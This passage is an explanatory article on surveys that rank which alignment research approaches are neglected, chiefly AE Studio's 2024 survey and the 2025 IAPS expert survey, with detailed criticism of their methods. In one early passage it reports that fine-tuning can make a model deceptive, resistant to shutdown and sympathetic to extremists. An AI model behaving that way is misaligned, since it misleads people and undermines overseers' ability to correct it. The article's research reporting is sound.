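# Surveys of alignment researchers on which research approaches are neglected

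## What does it mean to call an alignment research approach neglected?

Alignment research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and policy. Much of the difficulty is that the systems researchers worry about most do not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for an audience inside the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

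Alignment research has to divide a limited number of people among many lines of work, and since 2023 several groups have tried to find out how well it does so. Some have asked researchers which approaches look promising or under-covered, and one team has compiled a yearly list of what the field works on. People often use the word "neglected" when discussing these surveys and the list, but they use it to make quite different claims.

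### Empirical, theoretical and conceptual work

Empirical work consists of experiments on existing AI models. In recent research on emergent misalignment, for example, researchers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a single antisocial task and then observe how it behaves in other situations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reports that such training can make a model deceptive, resistant to shutdown and sympathetic to extremists, although nobody trained or rewarded those behaviours directly.

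Theoretical work mainly produces mathematics or formal models. For instance, researchers who study asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety process will make a system meet a stated specification in the limit, given enough training time, network capacity and good human data. They can do this without running a model. Their difficulty is that any real training run falls short of the limit.

Conceptual work produces definitions, arguments and problem statements, with or without mathematics. One example is deciding what counts as a lie by a language model. Some researchers who build lie detectors require an intent to deceive, while others count any statement that the model believes to be false. A detector will measure the wrong thing if it is built on the wrong definition or a mistaken idea of what "believes" could mean for a neural network. Settling these questions takes argument more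 than experiment or proof.

These kinds overlap. Agent foundations, which studies what agency, goals and rational choice are without assuming a particular AI design, is both theoretical and conceptual. An older scheme, from adamShimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), had only two categories, "conceptual" for mathematical and philosophical work and "applied" for experimental work. In the comments, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early conceptual work, asked where software experiments on entirely new foundations for AI would go. adamShimi replied that the categories applied to pieces of research, not researchers, so the experiments would be applied and the rest conceptual. Bensinger suggested two scales instead, one from familiar to novel kinds of AI and the other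 from whiteboard work to coding.

Surveys have mostly used coarser categories than any of these. AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment projects, used a single category for "theory work" in its 2024 poll, reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offered respondents 20 categories. One of them, "Theoretical foundations and provable safety in AI systems", covers topics from formal verification and control theory to decision theory. Neither survey has an obvious category for research into what deception is. A low score for "theory" might therefore reflect respondents' views of proofs, of philosophical argument or of both.

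### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The technical sense of neglectedness comes from effective altruism, a movement concerned with where money and effort do the most good. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry, Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presented it in this form:

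good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase per extra dollar. Multiplying the three gives the good done per dollar, because the other terms cancel. Neglectedness depends only on how much the problem already receives, since a dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a large one. The resource can also be measured in years of someone's work instead of dollars.

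To see how the factors trade off, suppose a donor has $100,000 to give to one of two research approaches, and progress on either would be equally valuable.

| | Popular approach | Obscure approach |
|---|---|---|
| Current yearly spending | $50 million | $2 million |
| Importance: units of good per 1% of the problem solved | 10 | 10 |
| Tractability: % of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.01 |
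| Neglectedness: % more resources from the $100,000 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Good done by the $100,000 | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 10 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.5 |

The gift does more good in the obscure approach, even though that approach is ten times less tractable, because its budget is 25 times smaller. If its tractability were 0.002 instead of 0.01, the same gift would do 0.1 units of good there, half of what it would do in the popular approach. A low enough value for either of the other two terms will outweigh a small budget.

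The case for giving neglectedness any weight rests on diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that people take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar or person achieves less. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does against global health. The same bias can affect a comparison between one small theoretical agenda and the whole of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing it with "leverage", meaning how the work already under way affects the value of more work, which also covers cases where returns stay constant or rise.

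The surveys do not apply the formula as it stands. O'Brien and colleagues asked only about importance and tractability, and defined tractability as what spending about $10 million over two years would achieve. This measures progress per dollar, which is the product of the formula's second and third terms. A respondent who took the wording literally would already have accounted for an area's current funding, but they did not ask for that judgement separately, so it cannot be recovered from the answers.

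### Four claims that "neglected" can express

In the simplest sense, an approach is neglected if few people work on it, but the count depends on who qualifies. In June 2026, *PSA*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, said that almost nobody was directly working on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. Its two writers added that they were neutral on whether this was good or bad. One commenter replied that the number of people doing "direct alignment work" was probably a few hundred, because the commenter included research on today's models whose lessons should carry over to stronger ones. The two sides could agree on what each researcher does and still report different totals.

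The stronger claim that an approach has fewer people than it merits requires a head-count, a judgement of merit and some explanation of why people stay away. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only where others neglect the problem for bad reasons. It gives ageing as a difficult case, because few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think it very hard to solve. Both good and bad reasons have been offered for the neglect of conceptual alignment research. adamShimi argued in 2021 that applied work had outgrown it because applied work fits inside machine learning, involves experiments and uses skills that universities teach, none of which is much evidence of merit. According to Bensinger, MIRI moved towards other projects while still thinking its older work useful, because it had come to expect advanced AI sooner and doubted that there was time to finish. If he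 was right about the time, some of the move away from that work was sensible.

Somebody choosing a job or a grant needs to know whether one more person would add more to an approach than they would elsewhere. The formula expresses this claim, which can be false even when an approach merits more people. An approach might deserve a hundred researchers and have twenty, yet have nobody free to supervise the twenty-first. 80,000 Hours thinks it possible that very small fields even show increasing returns for a while. Good evidence would be an estimate of what recent newcomers achieved compared with similar people in other areas. Asking for opinions is easier, but respondents may interpret the question differently. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked in February 2026 whether various fields should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin". A commenter guessed that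 some respondents had imagined every field growing, while others had imagined a fixed total in which more for one field meant less for another.

The complaint may also be that the whole list of current approaches has gaps, even if every approach on it has plenty of staff. AE Studio asked researchers separately whether current agendas cover the space of plausible approaches. Testing such a claim properly would require an independent map of that space, and nobody has a complete one. Researchers can instead be asked what is missing, as both AE Studio and O'Brien and colleagues did in open questions. Agreement that there are gaps is weak support for any particular proposal, since two people can agree and have entirely different gaps in mind. Gaps can be empirical as well as theoretical. Shallow Review's yearly list has an entry on AE Studio's own programme, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*,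 which describes a search for good but overlooked empirical ideas.

### Opinion surveys and inventories

Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and inventories. In an opinion survey, people rate approaches or name what they think is missing. An inventory records who does what and what they have published. The main inventory here is the yearly Shallow Review, which is organised by research agenda, meaning a cluster of papers and people with a shared aim or method. A typical entry gives the agenda's general approach, some names, a list of outputs and an estimate of staff in full-time equivalents (one person's full working time). The entry on AE Studio's programme, for example, gives an estimate of 15. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, offered funding and staff estimates as a possible "reasonable proxy" for the size of an effort.

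An inventory is the natural source for claims that few people work on an approach, and a survey is the natural source for claims about its merit. Showing that an approach gets less attention than it deserves takes both, preferably with the same definitions, which they rarely share. The effect of adding one more researcher is harder to determine, because a staff estimate only counts the people already working on the approach, and a poll only collects respondents' guesses about what another person would add.

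Each source also has a limitation that matters for conceptual work. A survey reflects whoever chose to answer it. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* used only public information and says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper on. Conceptual research often starts as conversation, private drafts and forum posts, and adamShimi observed in 2021 that machine learning conferences and journals almost never published it. When an inventory lists little conceptual research, the way it was compiled may be part of the reason.

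A few documents fit neither description neatly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is closer to a survey than to an inventory. It presents one interviewer's reading of a loose set of semi-structured conversations, and cautions that people who did not voice a view may still have held it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was negotiated. The organisers drew proposals from earlier reports, circulated a draft to a steering committee and conference participants, and revised it towards points of broad agreement. It therefore lists shared priorities, but does not show how opinions were distributed or how many people work on each priority.

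The main efforts since 2023 are these:

- 2023: the first Shallow Review, an inventory of research agendas.
- 2024: AE Studio's opinion survey of alignment researchers, which Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) also wrote up in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.
- May 2024: the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews.
- 2024: an IAPS inventory of technical safety research at AI companies, by Delaney, Guest and Williams.
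- 2024: the second Shallow Review.
- December 2024 to March 2025: the IAPS opinion survey, published in May 2025.
- 2025: the first Singapore Consensus, a negotiated list of priorities.
- 2025: the third Shallow Review, covering the year to 30 November.
- February 2026: the opinion survey of AI safety leaders before the Summit on Existential Security.
- August 2026: *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interviews on research with human subjects.
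- August 2026: the updated Singapore Consensus.
- 2 December 2026: Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, an inventory of projects at four training programmes.

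## What did alignment researchers say in the 2024 AE Studio survey?

AE Studio is a software and data science consultancy that spends its profits on research. It first focused on brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, hoping they would one day make people capable enough to solve problems like alignment. In December 2023 it announced that it now expected advanced AI sooner, so it would build an alignment team to pursue neglected research directions. About seven weeks later it began asking alignment researchers what they thought of their field.

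### AE Studio's stake in the answer

In its December announcement, AE Studio had already made most of the argument it later drew from the survey. It argued that the space of plausible alignment approaches is vast and that researchers had properly explored only a small part of it. The leading agendas might have reached a local maximum, meaning they are better than similar approaches but worse than something quite different that nobody has tried. AE Studio therefore wanted to try many approaches at once, or take "many shots on goal".

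If *n* approaches each have an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For fifty approaches, that is about 40% if each has a 1% chance, and about 5% if each has a 0.1% chance. This assumes the approaches fail for separate reasons. Fifty projects that share one mistaken idea about the brain are little more likely to succeed than one. The case for trying many approaches therefore depends heavily on how good the untried ones are, which a survey of researchers might help to estimate.

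The announcement listed ten ideas. Several grew out of the company's work on brain data, such as building the mechanisms behind human empathy into AI systems, or training models on signals from people's brains. Others involved little or no research, such as start-ups that sell safety products and lobbying governments to fund alignment work. AE Studio called the list its first-pass best guesses and asked readers to send in better ones.

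As a company hiring people to work on neglected approaches, AE Studio benefits if researchers agree that such approaches exist and matter. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that they were personally excited about neglected approaches, and wrote that they had tried to balance plain reporting of the results against their own views of what the results implied. They also released the anonymised answers and analysis code in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, so outsiders can check the counts. Outsiders cannot change which questions were asked, however, and most readers will have seen the results through AE Studio's interpretation.

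### How the survey worked

AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!*, a LessWrong post of 3 February 2024, invited people to fill in an anonymous Google Form that was expected to take 10 to 15 minutes. Two commenters said it took them 20 and 30 minutes. Another asked whether someone who had taken an introductory course or was still in a training programme counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that the form would record such details and that it encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to respond.

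About 125 people took AE Studio's 2024 survey of alignment researchers. For each response from an alignment researcher with current grant funding, the company donated $40 to an AI safety organisation of the respondent's choice. It donated $3,720 in total, which implies 93 eligible responses, or about three-quarters of the sample. Most respondents were under 30 and 84% were men. About 40% had been in the field for at least two years, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. They worked at about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, although some readers doubted that the sample matched what people picture when they hear "alignment researcher". A companion survey put similar questions to about 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment.

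The survey had three parts, beginning with background questions and then standard psychological scales for personality, moral values, risk-taking, self-control and patience. Berg and colleagues included the scales partly because they thought researchers' temperaments might help explain why the field overlooks some promising directions. For instance, they suggested that risk aversion could keep people away from bold work, and AE Studio reported that fewer than 15% of respondents were strongly inclined to take risks.

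The last part was about alignment itself. Respondents answered on a five-point Likert scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They answered each item twice, first for themselves and later to predict what the alignment community as a whole believed. Berg and colleagues could then compare the two sets of answers to test for a false-consensus effect, in which people wrongly assume that others share their views.

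### Evaluations first, theory last

For the ratings of research directions, AE Studio condensed the first Shallow Review into four broad categories. Respondents ranked them in this order, from most to least promising:

- Understanding existing models, through evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and interpretability.
- Controlling the AI, for example by removing deception, editing models or making their goals more robust.
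- Making the AI solve it, which means using AI systems to do alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment programme was the best-known example.
- Theory work, including AI designs with provable safety and research on corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction.

To produce the ranking, Berg and colleagues scored each answer from −2 for "very unpromising" to +2 for "very promising" and added up the scores, so a category's total could range from about −250 to +250. They published the totals as a chart, and their text gives no percentages for the four categories. The totals also don't show how much respondents disagreed. If sixty respondents call an area very promising and sixty call it very unpromising, it scores zero, as it would if all of them were neutral. A middling or low total for theory could come from general indifference or from a split between enthusiasts and sceptics,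 and the difference would matter to somebody deciding whether to fund it.

The order has some independent support. In a comment on AE Studio's write-up, a representative of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, reported that applicants and interested mentors for its summer 2024 round had similar priorities. They also preferred work on understanding existing models to the two middle categories, and those categories to theory, such as agent foundations and cooperative AI. They probably overlapped with the survey's respondents, since 26 respondents chose MATS to receive their donation. Still, applicants and prospective mentors have more at stake than people answering a survey.

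Respondents also predicted the community's ranking accurately, which they often failed to do on other questions. The table's percentages on AI capabilities come from *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which AE Studio published in September 2024. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

| Topic | Respondents' own view | Their prediction of the community's view |
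|---|---|---|
| Promise of the four kinds of research | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |
| Avoiding alignment work that might also advance AI capabilities | About 70% disagreed | Much more support |
| Capabilities and alignment as mutually exclusive goals | About 65% disagreed | Much more agreement |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
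| A more multidisciplinary field | More than 55% in favour | A lukewarm response |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Less hopeful |

Researchers rated theory the least promising category and correctly predicted that their colleagues would too. This counts against one possible explanation of why few people work on theory, which is that researchers privately think well of it but stay away because they believe their colleagues don't. If that were so, they would have rated theory higher than they expected the community to, much as they did with multidisciplinary work. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right about theory.

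AE Studio found that respondents who were less patient about money tended to be more supportive of theory work (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). The survey measured patience with part of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, in which people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Their choices give a discount rate, *k*, which is higher for less patient people. In the usual model, a sum *A* that arrives after *D* days is worth *A* ÷ (1 + *kD*) today, so somebody who is indifferent between $50 now and $80 in 60 days has a *k* of 0.01.

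This correlation is weak, although AE Studio called it moderate. Patience accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in how people rated theory (r² ≈ 0.04). With 125 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.01 to 0.35. The correlation could also plausibly be due to chance, because comparing the form's dozen or so trait scores with four ratings should produce one or two correlations this strong even if no real relationship exists.

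AE Studio suggested that people who discount the future more heavily feel less urgency about alignment, and so are more open to work without an immediate use. But the same write-up also suggested that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because these offer tangible progress in the short term. If so, people who discount the future heavily should favour them most and theory least. The correlation is small, however, so there is little to explain.

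### What respondents wrote about neglect

Respondents could answer an optional question in two parts, "What, if anything, do you think is neglected in the current alignment research landscape?" and "Why do you think it is neglected?" They could name approaches that the four categories in the ratings left out. Two more open questions covered what distinguishes a typical alignment researcher and any other insights respondents had about the field.

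AE Studio received too many answers to reproduce, and it acknowledged having strong views on the questions. To keep those views out, it had a language model summarise the pooled answers, and it posted the summary alongside the anonymised originals. It then chose four takeaways, which it called "opinionated", so its views could still have influenced the selection.

According to the takeaways, respondents considered the field small, insular and poorly coordinated, with little agreement on strategy and too much deference to a few leading thinkers. They worried that the field had no objective way to measure whether research was having an effect and no good way to correct its own mistakes. Some thought that vague standards for who counts as an alignment researcher rewarded good communicators over people who made progress. These problems could lead the field to overlook empirical ideas as easily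 as theoretical ones.

Among the gaps that respondents named, AE Studio highlighted those involving other disciplines. Several respondents wanted to work with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, and there were also mentions of neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology, ethics and philosophy. More than one respondent brought up epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. One complained that the field was full of "computer scientists who don't know much about human nature". AE Studio was also pleased that respondents listed research on brain-like AGI, meaning AI that works on similar principles to the human brain, as a neglected approach they thought promising for newcomers.

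That list resembles AE Studio's own programme. People outside the company may have independently noticed the same gaps, an invitation from a company known for brain-computer interfaces may have attracted people with similar interests, or AE Studio may have noticed the answers it liked most. The takeaways do not include a count of how many respondents named each gap, which would help to separate these explanations. They also do not include any call for more mathematics or agent foundations. Philosophy and game theory come closest, since both could contribute to conceptual or theoretical work, but AE Studio reported them as ways to make the field more multidisciplinary.

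The takeaways contain less on the second half of the question, why the field neglects these things. The MATS representative suggested one reason in the comments, that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. If so, a researcher might avoid an unusual approach simply because nobody would fund it.

### From poor coverage to neglected approaches

Respondents generally disagreed that current alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, with "somewhat disagree" the most common answer. They also disagreed that current agendas covered the space of plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues concluded from these two results that additional neglected approaches were "very much worth identifying and pursuing".

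The "on track" result only weakly supports this conclusion. A field can be off track because it has the wrong approaches, or because it has the right ones but too few people or too little time. More than 60% of the same respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which would make sense if they thought time was short. Within the month, AE Studio also used the result in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* to argue for founding companies. New research directions, new companies and a pause are all reasonable responses to a field that is behind, and the survey did not ask people to choose between them.

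The coverage result comes closer to supporting the argument. If there are plausible approaches that nobody has tried, trying some of them is at least worth considering. But "plausible" is a low bar, and the chance that at least one of many approaches succeeds depends heavily on how likely each one is to work. Two researchers could agree that coverage is poor, but if one gives each untried approach a 1% chance and the other gives it 0.1%, they should reach quite different conclusions about whether to fund fifty of them.

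The low rating of theory makes the argument even harder to support. Berg and colleagues wrote that the neglected approaches they favoured "would likely all fall into the unpopular 'theory work' bin". If they were right, AE Studio would be relying on respondents' dissatisfaction to justify the search for neglected approaches while setting aside the same respondents' low opinion of the category those approaches belong to.

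Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers preferred evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more direct, measurable and prestigious, and that the field had settled into a local optimum as a result. They may be right, but AE Studio did not ask respondents to explain their ratings, and it had made the same suggestion about a local optimum in December, before it had any answers. The ratings are just as consistent with respondents having looked at the evidence for each approach and preferred the ones that seemed to work. If prestige distorts researchers' answers about promise, it might also distort their answers about coverage.

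A better defence is that it is easier to see that gaps exist than to judge the value of filling them, so researchers might be reliable about the first and unreliable about the second. They were also rating a whole category, and most theoretical projects could be unpromising while a few are excellent. A funder who chooses individual projects cares more about the few. Berg and colleagues warned against concluding that people should abandon theory for interpretability, and many respondents made a similar point in their written answers: the ratings show only what current researchers think, within categories borrowed from one review.

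AE Studio's ideas may not belong under theory. Of the ten in its announcement, only the proposal to help develop provably safe designs clearly matches the survey's description of theory work, and the 2025 Shallow Review lists the company's general approach as engineering. If most of the ideas are empirical, the low score for theory doesn't count against them, because respondents never rated those ideas. But in that case, the argument from poor coverage doesn't support theory either. It supports looking for overlooked approaches in general, and respondents put theory last on the only question specifically about it.

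These answers don't directly measure neglect, because respondents rated only how promising each approach was. They could rate interpretability above theory and still want the next researcher to go into theory, if they thought interpretability already had enough researchers. On the EA Forum version of AE Studio's write-up, a commenter made a related criticism of the companion survey, which used the same scale. The commenter said that people can call everything promising, and that the word may suggest early-stage work, whatever its priority. Berg replied that, as a guide to action, he would give more weight to the commenter's own survey, which was larger and had asked more precisely about resources. The same criticism applies to the alignment ratings, although if "promising" does favour early-stage work, it should have raised the ratings of neglected approaches, and theory still came last.

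### How the "one in ten" figure has travelled

AE Studio has kept using the "on track" result in its publicity. In 2025, it wrote on its website that it had surveyed "top alignment researchers" and that fewer than one in ten believed today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. By November 2026, AE Studio no longer mentioned a survey and stated the figure in the present tense, as a fact about alignment researchers in general.

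The figure no longer means what it did in the survey. The survey asked whether current alignment *research* was on track. People who answered yes may have expected that research to produce better methods than today's, so they would not necessarily agree with the website's sentence. The open invitation on LessWrong also did not select for "top" researchers, although some senior people responded. Fewer than one in ten respondents agreed, but the scale had a neutral midpoint, so the rest did not necessarily disagree.

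The answers date from February and March 2024, when most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, or by early 2029. Berg and colleagues thought that a field planning on more than five years might be wise to fund some faster agendas in case AGI came sooner. Expectations have since moved earlier, and by late 2026 forecasters commonly expected very capable AI by early 2029. This change could easily have lowered researchers' rating of theory further, since slow research has less time to produce results. MIRI gave a similar reason for moving away from its older work. The change could also have made researchers less confident that the field is on track.

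Some researchers have become more optimistic about existing methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. These are only two people, and Transformer disagrees with them. But if more researchers came to share their views, more would think the field is on track, and the case for exploring neglected approaches, including theoretical ones, would be weaker.

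## How did experts rank theoretical work in the 2025 IAPS survey?

The IAPS survey covered 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, at least a dozen of them theoretical, and experts rated some of the theoretical areas much higher than others. AE Studio's respondents gave all of theory a single rating, so their answers don't show whether they favored some kinds over others.

### How the survey worked

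O'Brien and colleagues based their list of research areas largely on a 2024 review of open problems in making language models safe. They revised it after consulting about 15 experts, then tested the survey on a small group. The final list has 105 areas in 20 categories. All are technical, but they extend well beyond alignment to subjects such as privacy, fairness and the security of data centres.

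The 2025 IAPS survey went to 515 researchers, mainly people who had published work illustrating one of its research areas. Fifty-three answered between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. About half worked at universities and nearly all the rest at companies or non-profits. Most specialized in machine learning or computer science.

Respondents began by choosing one or more categories that matched their expertise, and they saw only the areas in those categories. For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, on a five-point Likert scale. They could also skip an area or answer "I don't know". In paraphrase, the statements were:

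- **Importance:** solving this area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted funding over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress on this area's challenges.

The average respondent assessed about ten areas, so the average area had only about five raters.

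In the IAPS survey, the people who rated areas under "Theoretical foundations and provable safety in AI systems" had all picked that category as one they knew, whereas anyone who took AE Studio's survey could rate theory, even if they had never worked on it. Each of the category's six areas had 10 to 12 raters, more than in any other category except the science of evaluation. O'Brien and colleagues worried that experts might favour their own fields. If they did, the theory scores are too high, and lukewarm scores are harder to attribute to outsiders' bias. But the category is broad, so a specialist in control systems for robots could have chosen it without any special knowledge of decision theory.

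### The promise score and the top of the ranking

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by "promise score", which is an area's mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability. Eliciting latent knowledge, for example, had a mean importance of 4.25 and a mean tractability of 3.25, so its promise score is 4.25 × 3.25 = 13.81. The maximum is 5 × 5 = 25. An area would score 9 if its raters were all neutral about both statements, and 16 if they all chose "agree" for both.

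The ranking covers 76 areas. It excludes 29 others that had fewer than three ratings on either question, including every area under ethics and fairness. Some of the excluded work is conceptual, such as research on how to reconcile conflicting definitions of fairness.

Experts gave the highest score, 21.25, to "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", which is about forecasting the new abilities that models gain as they grow. Tests of whether models could help somebody build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second (20.22), followed by tests for deception, scheming and persuasion (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of hacking ability (19.13).

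These are mostly empirical fields, but the top-ranked one is less clearly so. O'Brien and colleagues counted it as evaluation-focused, but the description that respondents saw begins with "formalizing" the emergence of new capabilities and includes the question of whether scale alone can produce some of them. A mathematical theory of emergence and an experiment would fit that description equally well.

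### Where the theoretical areas came

The table lists the areas closest to theoretical work. Where the two questions had different numbers of raters, it gives both.

| Rank (of 76) | Area | What researchers study | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Theoretical foundations for evaluation | Principled ways to predict and classify what models can do | 4.07 | 3.81 | 15, 16 | 15.50 |
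| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | How to get a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 | 13.81 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust architectures | AI designs simple enough to prove things about | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 | 13.06 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | Formal rules for rational and safe choice | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 | 11.84 |
| 54 | Formal verification | Proofs that a system meets a safety specification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 | 11.80 |
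| 59 | Embedded agency | How an agent can reason about a world that contains it | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 | 10.96 |
| 68 | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | Why large networks cope with data they have not seen | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3 | 8.89 |
| 71 | Causal incentives | Cause-and-effect models of what an agent has reason to do | 2.90 | 2.90 | 10 | 8.41 |
| 72 | Control theory | The mathematics of keeping a changing system stable | 3.09 | 2.60 | 11, 10 | 8.04 |
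| 74 | Double descent | Why error can fall, rise and fall again as models grow | 2.00 | 3.33 | 3 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation | Which of many possible solutions training tends to find | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Loss landscape analysis | The shape of the error function that training tries to minimise | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 | 4.67 |

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report information that it holds internally but that its ordinary output does not show. For example, a model that predicts a security camera's footage might hold the information that a thief has tampered with the camera. O'Brien and colleagues put this area under interpretability, although researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, first posed it as a theoretical problem. Work on embedded agency starts from a flaw in standard models of rational choice, which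 treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about and has limited resources for reasoning.

Verifiable architectures received a middling score, but raters disagreed about them more than about any other approach in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of the ratings, which together with the means is enough to work out how the twelve raters answered. On tractability, five strongly agreed that $10 million would bring real progress, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. On importance, eight or nine agreed, most of them strongly, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral. By contrast, the sixteen people who rated research on detecting hidden capabilities all gave it a 4 or a 5 on both questions, apart from a single 3. AE Studio's published totals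 left open whether theory's low score came from general indifference or from a split, but the IAPS ratings show a split, at least for this part of theory.

Some theoretical and conceptual work in other categories ranked above every area in the theory category. "Transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols" came 16th, with a score of 17.00. It includes questions that interest decision theorists, such as whether agents cooperate more when they can read each other's code or know that they reason alike. "Justify value choices for alignment" came 37th, with 14.00. It seeks philosophical grounds for building some values into AI rather than others, and is perhaps the most purely conceptual area on the list. Only four or five people rated these two areas.

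### Did theory cluster at the bottom?

O'Brien and colleagues wrote that theoretical approaches "clustered at the bottom" of the ranking. Their three examples, double descent, implicit bias and loss landscapes, took the last three places. All three belong to classical learning theory, the mathematics of why training works. Each had three raters, probably the same three people, because respondents chose whole categories. Their ratings are weak evidence of how experts would rank research on agents or proofs of safety.

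The phrase fits agent foundations less well. Decision theory and embedded agency came 53rd and 59th, with ten and eleven raters, and both scored somewhat above the neutral 9. Verifiable architectures and formal verification also landed in the lower middle of the ranking. The phrase fits causal incentives and control theory better, since they had about ten raters each, scored slightly below 9 and finished in the bottom six.

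Some empirical techniques ranked just as low. Feature and circuit analysis, a core method of interpretability, came one place below embedded agency. Training models on feedback from other AI systems, which AI companies do routinely, came 69th, with ten respondents rating it. Respondents seem to have preferred evaluation, monitoring and the study of interacting agents to most other kinds of work, including theory.

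The low scores also had different causes. Raters gave double descent 3.33 for tractability but only 2.00 for importance, so they thought researchers could make progress on it but doubted that this progress would prevent disasters. Embedded agency, decision theory, formal verification and verifiable architectures scored higher for importance than for tractability. Raters were fairly willing to believe that solutions in these areas would matter, but were less sure that $10 million would bring them closer.

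The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a higher opinion of learning theory than the respondents did, and includes it in the research agenda of its Alignment Project, a funding programme. Trained systems can fail when they meet unfamiliar inputs, when someone deliberately tries to trick them, or when the training signal rewards the wrong thing. According to AISI, learning theory can make alignment problems more tractable by helping researchers predict such failures, prove that some goals are impossible and design better algorithms. Respondents may not have had these uses in mind, since only one of the four descriptions they saw in this category mentions safety.

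### Important but hard to advance

O'Brien and colleagues separately listed nine areas with large gaps between importance and tractability. Six are about security, such as controlling access to models and protecting supply chains. The other three are about understanding or supervising models: how language models reason (a gap of 1.50), eliciting latent knowledge (1.00), and iterated distillation and amplification (0.78), which uses weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones.

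Eliciting latent knowledge is the clearest example of a theoretical problem that raters considered important but hard. Its importance score of 4.25 is higher than those of two areas in the top fifteen. Formal verification has the next largest gap between importance and tractability in the table, at 0.73, followed by verifiable architectures at about 0.6. The gap is about 0.5 for decision theory and embedded agency, and zero for causal incentives.

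O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that slow research was likely to do badly on a question about two years and $10 million. It is harder to tell what else lowered the tractability scores, because the published comments on obstacles to progress cover only four highly ranked areas, none of them in the theory category. Raters may have thought the proofs too difficult, the field too short of people, or the right questions too hard to find. The concern about difficult proofs looks quite different now than it did in early 2025.

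### What AI-written proofs change

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that language models could solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories meant to criticise AI companies, so they had little reason to overstate what the models could do.

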